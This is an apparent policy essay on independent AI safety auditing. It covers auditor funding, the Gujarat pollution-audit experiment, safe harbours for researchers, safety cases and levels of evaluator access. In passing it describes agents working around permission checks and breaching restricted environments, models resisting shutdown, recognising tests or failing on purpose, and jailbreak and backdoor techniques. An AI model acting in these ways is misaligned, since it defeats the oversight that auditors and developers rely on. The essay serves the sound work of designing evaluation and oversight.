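California's SB 53 was the template for these laws, but the state has not yet decided how to apply it. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, sets out the state's choices. It describes the law as a way to gather evidence while policymakers are still uncertain. Companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, and government bodies check their claims.

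A law requiring audits has to specify which companies it covers. Revenue and computing power are easy to measure, and a rule based on them reduces the problem New York City had with companies exempting themselves. But such a rule can miss a smaller developer whose model is just as capable, particularly if training becomes cheaper.

California must also decide how detailed the frameworks have to be. The level of detail will largely determine whether audits are useful in both California and Illinois, because auditors can hold a company only to what it has written down. More detail would help auditors, but a company that has to specify every test in advance might keep running an outdated one to stay in compliance. The state could require precise commitments on things that change slowly, such as who can stop a release, and let companies change their test methods as long as they explain each change.

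The state would also have to choose how to sort the incident reports that companies send in. A report of the attack on Hugging Face would stand out in any system. A single report of an agent quietly working around a permission check would be easy to overlook, though a hundred such reports might reveal a pattern. Singer and colleagues want the state to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents, and to prepare for AI that fully automates AI research.

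The report's writers and advisers come from several sides of the debate. Since working on it, one has joined Anthropic, another OpenAI, and a third the California Office of Emergency Services, which handles incident reports under SB 53. A fourth works at Transluce, which could gain business if the market for evaluations grew. The report discloses these positions, which illustrate how hard it may be for California to recruit experts with no connection to AI companies.

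Singer and colleagues conclude that California needs to strengthen its supply of qualified evaluators. The state's timetable is slow compared with the technology's progress. The criteria for verification organisations are due by January 2028 and registration becomes compulsory a year later, while METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it did a year ago. Until then, California can fine a company that breaks its own framework, but will have to rely heavily on the company's documents to detect violations.

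## The proposal that companies should not choose or pay their auditors

Illinois will require large AI developers to undergo a yearly audit from 2028, but each developer will hire its own auditor. This gives the developer influence over the auditor in three ways. It can choose an auditor with a reputation for leniency. It pays the auditor, who may lose future income by reporting bad news. It can also retaliate by refusing access to its next model, closing the auditor's accounts or suing.

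Companies can still influence auditors they don't pay. METR takes no money from AI companies, but it works inside Anthropic only because Anthropic invited it. Brundage and colleagues warn that the need for future access can discourage auditors from reporting critical findings, even if nobody makes a threat.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on what happens when companies can no longer choose or pay their auditors comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, highly polluting factories there have had to send the state regulator a yearly audit of their emissions. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor. The rules already contained safeguards like those now proposed for AI. Auditors needed technical qualifications, had to renew their certificates every two years, could not audit the same factory more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificates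 for an inaccurate report.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) report in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that regulators, auditors and factories all considered these audits unreliable. Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

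With the regulator's help, the researchers took all 473 eligible factories in two industrial regions and placed about half of them, chosen at random, under new rules for 2009 and 2010:

- A lottery decided which auditor each factory had to use.
- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
- Staff of independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' measurements, usually within a couple of weeks.
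- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat measurements. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the researchers also repeated measurements at factories still under the old rules, without warning the auditors. For particles in boiler smoke, the auditors had reported 93% of readings as within the legal limit, and 73% in a narrow band just below it. In the repeat measurements, only 19% were in that band and 59% were above the limit. Across all pollutants, 29% of the audit readings falsely showed that the factory complied.

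Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to report a false pass. Some false reporting continued, since 39% of the auditors' smoke readings still fell just below the limit, compared with 14% of the repeat measurements. Better auditors joining the scheme can't explain the improvement, because firms that worked under both sets of rules reported more pollution where the new rules applied. These included 15 of the 34 auditing firms in the second year.

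About six months after the last audits, factories under the new rules also polluted less than the others, by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary). Most of the difference was in water pollution, and the effect on air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few very dirty factories under the old rules widened the gap, which shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations if the most extreme readings are capped.

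Few factories moved from breaking the limit to meeting it. At factories whose waste water received no further treatment, one common measure of organic pollution averaged 191 milligrams per litre, against a limit of 30. A reduction of 0.21 standard deviations would lower that average by only about 43 milligrams per litre. The dirtiest factories made most of the cuts, and Duflo and colleagues link this to the regulator keeping its harshest penalties for factories far over the limit. In the year before the experiment, the regulator had cut off the utilities of about one factory in ten.

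The experiment introduced the four changes together, and its sample was too small to test each one separately. Reported pollution jumped when auditors began receiving bonuses for accuracy, which suggests that the bonuses had an effect of their own, but this comparison between years was not randomised. Duflo and colleagues argue that each change depends on the others. A factory could still bribe an auditor assigned by lottery if nobody repeated the measurements, and lenient auditors would still win business without the lottery, even if measurements were repeated. Paying auditors from a central pool would also achieve little if factories could still choose them. The experiment therefore offers little support for AI proposals that change only where auditors' pay comes from.

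The new rules also did not lead more factories to take part. Each year, between 26% and 36% of the factories in each group submitted no audit.

### What carries over to AI

The finding about incentives is the most likely to apply elsewhere, because the same audit firms reported differently when their terms changed. Duflo and colleagues also cite a study that found a similar pattern in credit ratings. It compared an agency paid by the companies it rated with one paid by investors, and their ratings differed more when the company-paid agency had more business at stake. However, Duflo and colleagues caution that their own results may not hold in other industries.

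Repeat measurements would be harder to arrange for AI than for chimney smoke, which anyone with the right equipment can measure again and compare with a legal limit. Some safety claims allow a similar check. A second evaluator could rerun a random fifth of the first evaluator's jailbreak tests on the same version of the model, or search the same logs again for unmonitored agents. But METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol varied enormously depending on how METR counted cheating. If two honest auditors can differ that much, a bonus for matching the re-check would reward agreement rather than accuracy.

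A lottery also works better with many auditors. Gujarat had 42 auditing firms in the first year, all certified for the same kind of work. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that specialised organisations employed only a few hundred people full time to evaluate the safety of frontier AI. A random draw might assign a specialist in AI deception to assess a company's protection against biological weapons.

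The auditors in Gujarat could finish a visit in about a day. An AI auditor who wants to examine training records or interview engineers needs far more help from the company, and a company that dislikes its assigned auditor could answer slowly or supply as little as possible. Auditors assigned by lot would therefore also need a legal right of access.

The fixed fee deserves more attention than it usually gets. Part of the problem in Gujarat was that factories paid too little for auditors to do real audits. SecureBio had four days with Astra, which shows that time can run short in AI testing even when the auditor isn't underpaid. Whoever sets the fee should therefore probably also set a minimum length for the audit.

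### Anthropic's agreement with Accenture

Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will carry out the embedded evaluation described in Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). It will test and red-team models, assess their alignment and check their safeguards. Faculty was a British start-up with about 400 staff when Accenture agreed to buy it in January, according to Bloomberg's *Accenture Agrees to Buy UK’s Palantir Rival Faculty In AI Push* (2026). Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in capacity for this kind of evaluation.

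Anthropic chose Accenture and pays it directly. The announcement presents this as temporary, and AFP quotes Anthropic as saying that in the long term "funding should come from pooled or government sources." Until such sources exist, Anthropic plans to fund different evaluators in different ways, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic, ACN To Invest $1B Each In Frontier AI Evaluation*.

The two companies also do a great deal of other business together. When they formed a joint business group in December 2025, Anthropic (2025) announced that about 30,000 Accenture staff would receive training on Claude. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Accenture therefore sells services built on the product it evaluates. Finding a serious fault in Claude could damage Accenture's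 sales as well as Anthropic's, and paying for the evaluation from a pooled fund would not change that.

The agreement is not exclusive, and ITPro quotes Anthropic as saying that Accenture will do similar work for other AI developers. A firm with several such clients depends less on any one of them, but the joint business group would still give Accenture a particular interest in Anthropic's success.

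### METR's donors and its critics

METR lists among its donors the Audacious Project, which gave it its first large grant, the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation and the UK's AISI. It earns a small part of its income from a contract to advise the European AI Office. It cannot accept donations that employees of frontier AI companies make or direct. The roughly $71 million in commitments it announced in August 2026 will pay for work such as risk assessments and incident investigations, according to METR's *Updates*.

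David Sacks has criticized METR's ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. According to El Destape's *Revelan quiénes integran METR*, METR's staff include former employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and some of its main funders have links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources.

The writer Kevin Bass made a more specific accusation about METR's funding in September 2026. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna moved a stake in Anthropic into a nonprofit vehicle in 2025. Forbes put the stake at up to 0.8% of Anthropic, which could be worth more than $7 billion. Bass alleges that it helps to fund two philanthropic organisations, Good Ventures and Coefficient Giving, and that they support METR. Protos summarised his claim, without checking it, in *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety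 watchdog conflicted*.

Moskovitz replied that his foundation holds all the shares and that they bring him no personal benefit. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, wrote that the shares had not gone to his organisation. Neither organisation is on METR's published list of supporters, though the list ends with "many others". Even if Bass's account were entirely true, the conflict would be indirect, because it would involve a donor that might have less to give away if METR criticised Anthropic harshly. But financial auditors must be independent and also appear so, and METR could address much of this concern by publishing how much each large donor gives and whether that donor holds shares in AI companies.

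Gabriel Alfour, who advises ControlAI, a group that campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, thinks evaluators are too gentle with the whole industry. He argues that they depend on the companies, which decide when evaluators get access and what they must keep confidential. He says insiders have told him they cannot criticise AI companies publicly without losing access to the models. He also argues that evaluators and company staff share friends and career prospects, so an evaluator who writes a damning report may have to defend it to friends and explain it in a later job interview. More broadly, he objects that evaluations shift the burden of proof from companies to the public.

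Defenders of the evaluators answer that financial regulators also recruit from the banks they oversee, because few other people understand the business. They also argue that it is fairer to criticise particular decisions than to infer bias from someone's friends. METR says it has a policy on conflicts of interest and discloses any it cannot remove. Its critical reviews of Anthropic's risk reports also count in its favour.

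METR could respond to Sacks's criticism by changing its donors or hiring more people from outside the industry. Neither step would help much with Alfour's main complaint, because METR would still need Anthropic's permission for access.

### Other ways to pay and appoint auditors

Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC (*AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, 2026) that evaluators need a viable business model and that nobody has settled who will pay them. Brundage and colleagues list several options but don't recommend any yet, because there is little evidence on how well the options work. They call for more research.

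**A pooled fund** would collect money from several companies and pay auditors from a common account, as in Gujarat, so no auditor would depend on one client. But if contributions were voluntary, each company could still threaten to leave. If one of six equal contributors withdrew after a harsh report, the fund would lose a sixth of its income, and its managers would know the report was the reason. A regulator could run the pool instead, but its budget would then depend on politicians who may not want strict audits.

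**A levy** would make contributions compulsory, and it could be small. A charge of 0.1% of revenue would raise $500,000 from a developer with annual revenue of $500 million, about the cost of one audit at the lowest assurance level. Brundage and colleagues mention that an industry body could administer a levy, but if developers controlled that body, they would still choose their own auditors as a group.

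Insurers have the strongest interest in accurate audits when the losses are ordinary, such as when an agent deletes a customer's files. If a policy pays at most $100 million, a disaster that causes $10 billion in damage costs the insurer no more than one that causes $100 million. Insurers have also asked governments to let them exclude some AI risks from their policies, which would leave them no reason to pay anyone to check those risks.

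Large customers, such as hospitals and banks, could also pay for audits. They would want to know whether the product makes dangerous mistakes, but would care much less about an unreleased model that only the developer's staff use.

**Assigning auditors by lot** would stop a company from choosing a lenient one. It doesn't determine who pays the auditor, so it could be combined with any of these payment arrangements. Its main weakness is the shortage of specialists. If only three organisations could judge the risk of biological weapons, a company could cultivate good relations with all three. Frequent draws would make that harder, but would also replace auditors just as they had learned how the company works.

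Public funding already supports one large evaluator. The UK's AISI has £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, compared with 15 to 20 people at Apollo Research, by Brundage and colleagues' estimate. No AI company can cut AISI's budget, but AISI still did not get a working copy of GPT-5.5's final safeguards before the release.

### Researchers whom no company has selected

Outsiders such as academics and journalists can test AI models uninvited by opening an ordinary account and looking for faults. The company neither chooses nor pays them, but they may still need its permission, because its terms of use may forbid the test.

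| | Does the company choose them? | Does the company pay them? | How could the company retaliate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accenture at Anthropic | Yes | Yes | End the contract or other business |
| METR at Anthropic | Yes | No, but it provides free model access | End the access |
| Gujarat auditors under the new rules | No | No | The factory could not dismiss them |
| Researcher with an ordinary account | No | No | Close the account or sue |

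Uninvited researchers can find things that invited evaluators miss. Brundage and colleagues give the example of a user who splits a harmful task into harmless-looking pieces and spreads them across several accounts. Academics showed that this was possible, and investigators later found people doing it. An evaluator with a special account cannot properly test whether the company would notice, because the company knows who the evaluator is.

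In *Outsider Oversight* (2022), Raji, Xu and colleagues compared audits in fields such as finance, health and the environment, and argued that policy on algorithms had neglected the role of outsiders in audits. They also concluded that audits were unlikely to hold developers to account unless the institutions around the audits were carefully designed.

In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues proposed that companies promise not to sue researchers for good-faith research or suspend their accounts for it. A safe harbour is a promise or law that protects researchers who act in good faith. They consider companies' own programmes for researchers a poor substitute, partly because the company selects who takes part. They suggest that an independent body, such as a university, could help decide who qualifies.

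A researcher who finds a fault also needs somewhere to report it. In *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), Longpre, Klyman and colleagues recommend a standard form for reporting flaws and clear rules for the people who look for them. Companies would run disclosure programmes that cover many kinds of flaw and give researchers legal protection. A shared system would pass each report to everyone affected, which matters because a jailbreak that works on one company's model often works on others.

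A researcher protected by a safe harbour may still change very little if no regulator, newspaper or court takes up the finding. In *AI auditing* (2024), Birhane, Steed and colleagues examined audits by regulators, journalists, academics, law firms, civil society groups and consultancies, and found that only some led to accountability. They connect success with an audit's design, its methods and the institutions behind it.

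The main objection is that a criminal caught extracting instructions for a weapon could claim to be doing research, and that a published jailbreak could help others do the same. In response, Brundage and colleagues propose protecting only researchers who follow established good practice. They also say the law should avoid a gap in which nobody is liable for harm the researchers cause. Someone who sold a jailbreak instead of reporting it would get no protection.

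This answer works better for lawsuits than for account bans. A court can examine afterwards whether someone acted in good faith, but a company that sees a user asking about pathogens has to decide at once whether to suspend the account. Companies could reasonably promise not to sue over any good-faith test but, in the most dangerous subjects, protect researchers from suspension only if an independent body has confirmed their identity.

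Several AI companies already had narrower schemes in 2024, which mostly covered conventional security flaws. Anthropic and Meta promised legal protection to researchers who followed their disclosure policies. But each company kept the sole right to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith, so researchers about to publish something embarrassing could not rely much on the protection.

Safe harbours of this kind also do not cover the employees whom evaluators need to talk to. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it said were violations of its policies on sensitive company information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said publicly that they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, CNBC reports. OpenAI disputed their account and said it remained committed to working with independent safety organisations.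 Outsiders cannot tell who is right, but Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak to third parties. If so, even an evaluator that the company neither chose nor paid could find that no employees will answer its questions.

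## The proposal that developers should have to prove safety

Even if auditors had full access and independent funding, they would still have to find a problem before anyone had grounds to stop a company. Some critics want to put the burden of proof on the company instead, so that it could not build or release a powerful model until it had shown that the model was safe. This would matter most when the evidence is inconclusive. For example, Anthropic could not tell whether Mythos 5.1 had crossed the company's threshold for harmful manipulation, and it released the model. Under the critics' proposal, Anthropic would first have had to show that the model had not crossed the threshold.

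Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, accused the company of leaning towards releasing its models unless it had "incontrovertible evidence" of an immediate danger (Fortune, 2025).

### Alfour's argument against evaluations

Gabriel Alfour, the ControlAI adviser, goes much further than Brundage. He believes that evaluations do harm and that their funders should spend the money elsewhere. His argument runs as follows:

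1. An evaluation prevents harm only if someone has to act on a bad result. Apollo Research's own account of how its work reduces risk assumes that the law requires independent audits, and requires action when they find something worrying.
2. No such law exists. Alfour knew of no model that outside tests had blocked or delayed.
3. Leading experts have warned that AI could cause human extinction, but they disagree about how likely this is, when it might happen and how to prevent it. While they disagree so widely, caution should win.
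4. Evaluators start from the opposite assumption, that a company may carry on until a third party shows that a particular system is dangerous. The public then has to do the proving, through nonprofits and government bodies.

Alfour concludes that companies should have to prove "beyond a shadow of doubt" that their research will not kill everyone. He also argues that evaluators are not independent of the companies, and that evaluation draws money and talent away from campaigning for stricter laws. He proposes instead to warn the public and lawmakers directly about extinction and to press for a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He recommends ControlAI's campaign and discloses his connection to it.

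Several readers replied that laws now exist, including the EU's AI Act and state laws in California and New York. One added that evaluators had often helped to get such laws passed, but gave no example. The laws do exist, and Alfour's claim is out of date about outside checks. But most of what Alfour wants from the law is still missing. An auditor in Illinois will check whether a company follows its own safety framework, but the company does not have to prove its model safe before releasing it.

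A court could impose something closer to his rule. In late September 2026, Florida's attorney general asked for an emergency order to halt development of ChatGPT until third parties had approved its guardrails, according to Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. Mowshowitz did not know whether the lawsuit had merit, and other commentators doubted that it was compatible with constitutional free speech protections.

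Another reply to Alfour is that lawmakers find it hard to require something nobody knows how to do, but if evaluators already exist, a law only has to make their work compulsory. One reader compared this with the history of American drug law. Companies could once sell almost any medicine. Congress added rules over several decades, and by 1962, after a public outcry over a drug disaster, manufacturers had to prove that a drug was safe and effective before selling it.

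This history supports the evaluators, because the regulator that enforced the strict rule had developed under weaker ones. It also gives them reason for caution, because the strict rule followed a disaster, and if Alfour is right about extinction, nobody would be left to tighten the law afterwards.

A ban would also need evaluators to decide which systems come too close to superintelligence and to check that no one was building one in secret. ControlAI already uses test results in its campaign, such as Palisade Research's findings on models that resist being shut down. Alfour's objection is therefore strongest as a point about priorities. A reader gave it some support by arguing that telling officials what a model cannot do yet may leave them less worried than they should be.

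In *Evaluating AI is Hard; Not Evaluating AI is Stupid*, Manheim defends imperfect tests, arguing that even a bad one gives some information, especially to people who understand what it measures. This is convincing for tests that find a danger, since a single success at a harmful task shows that the model can do it, but a test that finds nothing is much weaker evidence that the model lacks the ability.

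### What a clean test leaves open

Suppose a model causes a certain harm with probability p each time someone uses it. The chance that n independent test runs all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. If they all pass, testers can rule out, with 95% confidence, any p that would have made that result less than 5% likely. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives an upper limit on p of about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3.

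| Test runs without a failure | Highest failure rate still possible (95% confidence) | Failures at that rate in ten million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | About 10% | About 1,000,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10,000 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 100 |
| 30,000,000 | 0.00001% | 1 |

The true rate may be far below the limit, or even zero, but the testers can't tell. OpenAI found that Astra never attacked the systems left as bait, and that result would be much stronger evidence after 3,000 runs than after 30.

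People accept limits like these for many products. If none of the 3,000 patients in a drug trial has a particular side effect, it could still affect 0.1% of patients, but doctors can watch for it and regulators can withdraw the drug. Those safeguards help little if a single occurrence would be a catastrophe. Automated testers might be able to ask a model 30 million short questions, but they are unlikely to manage 30 million attempts at a hacking task that takes hours.

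The formula also assumes that the runs are independent. A team that rewords 30 scenarios a hundred times each has 3,000 runs, but if the model behaves the same way in every version of a scenario, the team has learned about as much as it would from 30 runs.

More importantly, the limit applies only to uses that resemble the tests. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built for very long tasks that, when employees tried it out, failed in new ways the company's existing tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access and built new tests from those failures. Attackers' requests resemble the tests even less, because attackers search deliberately for the rare request that works, so a failure rate of one in a million for ordinary users is a poor guide to how often someone with a jailbreak will succeed.

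A model that recognises a test can pass it any number of times without being safe. *Towards a Science of AI Evaluations* gives the example of Volkswagen, whose cars switched to a cleaner mode during laboratory tests but on the road emitted up to 40 times the nitrogen oxides that US rules allowed. Repeating the laboratory test would not have revealed this. Volkswagen designed its cars to cheat, whereas a model might learn to behave differently in tests without anyone intending it.

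The UK's AISI states that its tests are not comprehensive assessments of a system's safety and that it does not aim to designate any system as "safe". Alfour cites this as a reason to put the burden of proof on developers. But developers' tests have the same limits as AISI's. If developers had to prove safety beyond doubt using only tests, the rule would in practice forbid any model that might conceivably cause a catastrophe. Alfour would probably welcome that result, but people who want a standard that some models could meet need a different kind of proof.

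### The safety case

Engineers in other dangerous industries use a more moderate standard. They write a safety case, which explains why the evidence justifies a particular use of a system. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) suggests that AI developers could do the same. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, describe the standard as "acceptably safe" in a given context. Under this standard, the developer still has to make the case for safety but doesn't have to remove every doubt.

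A safety case begins with a claim about a specific system, harm and setting. The developer argues for this claim by breaking it into smaller ones that would together establish it, and supplies evidence for each. Critics, preferably from outside the company, then look for gaps in the argument and for evidence too weak to support the smaller claims.

Imagine a company that wants to sell an AI agent to the public. It claims that the agent cannot shut down a power station through a cyberattack, even if a user asks it to. Its safety case might look like this, with the attacks a good critic would make:

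| Step in the argument | The company's evidence | The critic's attack |
|---|---|---|
| An attacker has to get from the station's office network into its control system | Plans of typical power stations | A supplier's remote connection may lead straight to the control system |
| The agent cannot get across | No success in 200 simulated attempts | A success rate of up to 1.5% is still possible |
| The testers drew out the agent's full ability | They used strong tools and a version that never refuses | The agent was still improving when it reached its token limit |
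| The agent did not fail on purpose | Nothing suspicious in its chain of thought | It may recognise a test without writing that down |
| Nobody can make it more capable after release | The model stays on the company's servers | Customers can connect it to new hacking tools |

The company could repair some of these steps by adding the supplier's connection to the simulation and running many more attempts. It would need to do so because an attacker with a 1.5% success rate would expect to succeed about 15 times in 1,000 attempts.

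The step about full ability is much harder to fix. To show that the agent cannot do something, the company needs an upper limit on its ability, but tests give only a lower limit. In AISI's simulated network attacks, for example, models were still improving at the highest token limit. A richer attacker or better tools might make the claim false.

Doubt also adds up over a long argument. If the company were 95% sure of each of the five steps, and the steps could fail independently, it would be only about 77% sure that all five held.

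At this point the company would probably stop claiming that the agent is unable to do harm and argue instead that its filters and monitoring would block an attack. That is a different safety case, and it depends on how well the safeguards resist jailbreaks. AISI's testers broke through GPT-5.6's safeguards in every round, so this case may be no easier to make. Still, the company and its critics would have learned exactly which assumption failed, which a list of test scores does not show.

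### OpenAI's guidelines for training

OpenAI partly accepted the principle on 28 September 2026, when it wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that "structured safety documentation should be required" before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a full safety case, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star". It doubts that a safety case for an AI model can yet be as rigorous as one for an aircraft or a nuclear plant, because each new level of ability brings complexity that nobody planned.

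The documents would cover how the company trains a model to behave, confines it and monitors what it does. 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article on a Chinese financial news site, explains who would judge them. Another member of staff first looks for flaws in the argument and writes a dissent with a separate estimate of the risk, and the training team has to respond. The documents then go to a group of senior leaders that includes the head of research or a vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Any member of the group can veto the training run. Internal oversight bodies can read the documents, and auditors are to have enough access to check them. If someone discovers a flaw that undermines the argument, such as a new security hole, the company has to start its plan for pausing the affected training.

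Individual vetoes are a strength because one doubtful executive can stop a run, but everyone who holds one works for OpenAI. Mowshowitz would add the board and members of the technical staff. He thinks the full list would be a great improvement, but doubts that it would be a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI.

The guidelines, which apply to reinforcement learning, also do not cover the use of a model inside the company or by customers, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. OpenAI published them before it had finished writing the framework behind them. Three days later, it resumed training its most advanced models after an 11-day pause, as The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* reports.

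In August, OpenAI had already held back its largest planned run to "establish more evidence of alignment before proceeding", as quoted in Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). On both occasions, OpenAI bore the burden of proof and decided for itself when it had met that burden.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that by 18 November the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, or from internal use to public release. It also says that the company's Safety Advisory Group, which its leaders can overrule, "may" review these decisions, and that a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them.

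Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, have since proposed a similar duty for the whole industry. Companies would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before their models passed each agreed level of ability. To pass the first level, a company would mainly have to show that it could still monitor its models. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that the proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits and what part governments would play.

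The levels would also be awkward to set, because OpenAI would base them largely on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next part of a text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and does not capture the gains a model makes by reasoning step by step. Outsiders cannot verify OpenAI's published figures because they come from its internal code. A company could therefore delay its duty to prove safety by reporting a measurement that understates its model's ability.

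OpenAI's policy blueprint would have CAISI, the federal testing body, evaluate the most capable models, and would require companies to take part. But in a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, OpenAI says that CAISI's role is "not to approve or block deployments". OpenAI therefore accepts that a developer should have to make a case, but would not let a government agency reject it. In drug law, the regulator can turn the manufacturer down, and the duty to prove safety would be worth much less if it could not.

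### A persuasive case for an unsafe system

The main objection to safety cases is that a company can write a convincing one for an unsafe system without lying. The company chooses the claim, divides it into steps and selects the evidence. A team that has worked on a model for months and wants to release it will naturally find the reassuring evidence more relevant, and a tidy argument can make an untested assumption look like an established fact.

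OpenAI's experience before the attack on Hugging Face shows how this could happen. Months earlier, two employees had warned executives by email that the company was not doing enough about security. The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) reports that executives told them the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. OpenAI says it is committed to safety and acts promptly on reported problems. If executives had written a safety case that spring, they could sincerely have listed the isolated test environment as a safeguard and left out the emails.

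The written dissent in OpenAI's guidelines is a sensible answer because it gives someone like those two employees a formal place to object, but it works only if staff feel free to use it. The open letter *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, by Korbak, Wang and Balesni, says that Jasmine Wang, one of the three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in the autumn, had helped to lead its safety case programme. *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, in Financial Express, reports OpenAI's reply that it has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. Even if OpenAI is right, a dissenter who remembers the dismissals may write more cautiously.

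Outside critics have less to fear than insiders, and they can resist a well-written argument. METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion that Opus 4.6 posed little risk from automated research, but found that Anthropic's reasoning did not support it. Apollo's work at OpenAI could provide a similar check on training. In a passage Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI describes its outside assessments as "complementing our safety cases". A safety case of this kind would have to rely on the four claims about subversion that Apollo will test.

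If Apollo finds that one of the claims is false, it can publish the finding but cannot stop a training run. A law that put the burden of proof on developers would have to give somebody outside the company the power to reject a safety case. That person would also need to see the evidence the company had left out, including any emails from worried employees.

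## Whether deeper access finds more

An outsider with the power to reject a safety case would have to decide how much evidence to ask for. Critics of current practice believe that evaluators who can only send a model questions and read its answers will miss the most serious faults. Developers reply that every further kind of access could leak secrets and takes up staff time. Google went further in 2021, while lobbying the European Union over the draft AI Act. It claimed that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than direct access to source code, and gave testing of inputs and outputs as an example.

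### The argument against black-box audits

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) calls Google's claim unsubstantiated and argues the opposite. Auditors can't try every possible input, so they have to guess which ones matter and can easily miss a jailbreak or a backdoor (a hidden trigger that changes how a model behaves). A developer who knows the test questions can also train the model to pass them without fixing the underlying fault.

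White-box access lets an auditor search for attacks more systematically. A program can calculate how each small change to an input would affect the model's output, and use this to find an attack that works. Researchers developed several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 this way, using models that anyone can download, then found that the attacks also worked on the closed models. The method is powerful, but outsiders can sometimes use it without access to the closed model's internals.

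Casper and colleagues give the example of an auditor checking whether a chatbot panders to its users' politics. With black-box access, the auditor can compare the answers it gives to people who call themselves conservative or liberal, but identical answers to a thousand questions don't guarantee identical answers to the next one. An auditor with white-box access could check whether the numbers the model computes internally contain any trace of the user's politics. If they don't, the model has no basis for pandering. But a poor search could miss a trace that exists, and Casper and colleagues accept that these methods are still imperfect.

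They also ask for "outside-the-box" access, meaning access to a model's code, training data, documents and internal test results. Auditors can use these to trace a fault to its cause and to focus on what the company did not test.

Casper and colleagues base their case on a survey of research techniques, not on a comparison of audits done with and without deeper access. Three of them worked at Apollo Research, an organization that evaluates AI models. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) gives more weight than they do to the advantages of black-box testing, which shows how a system actually behaves, works on any kind of model and avoids some of the risks of deeper access. But it treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit and leaves open when auditors need more. In practice, then, the disagreement is about how much each further kind of access adds and what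 its drawbacks are.

### Three levels of access and their costs

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between access to the model, information about it and the time allowed, and combines them into three Access Levels (ALs). ALs describe what an evaluator can use, unlike AI Assurance Levels, which describe how much confidence a conclusion deserves.

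| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | When it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Answers and chain of thought, checkpoints, a helpful-only version, filters on or off | Topics in the training data, the model's standing instructions, the company's statements about its own tests, details of safeguards | At least 20 business days | A minor update or a low-risk model |
| AL2 | Also retraining on the evaluator's own data, the probability of each output, filter responses | Also detailed test methods and the settings used in the product | At least 20 business days | A large jump in ability |
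| AL3 | Also all internal values, freer retraining, direct access to the filters | Also a breakdown of the training data, full internal test reports and transcripts | More than 20 business days | A release that depends on the evaluation |

At AL1, evaluators are likely to find only obvious weaknesses. The output probabilities at AL2 make rare behaviour easier to measure. If a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts, an evaluator who can only ask questions might need tens of thousands of attempts to estimate the rate, while one who can see the probabilities can estimate it almost directly. Retraining helps reveal knowledge that safety training has hidden. At AL3, evaluators can look inside the model for signs of deception or concealed abilities.

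Even AL1 would be an improvement for many evaluators. Apollo and the UK's AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, and METR had half the recommended time with Opus 5.5. An evaluator with five days also can't make much use of other kinds of access, such as a full set of internal reports.

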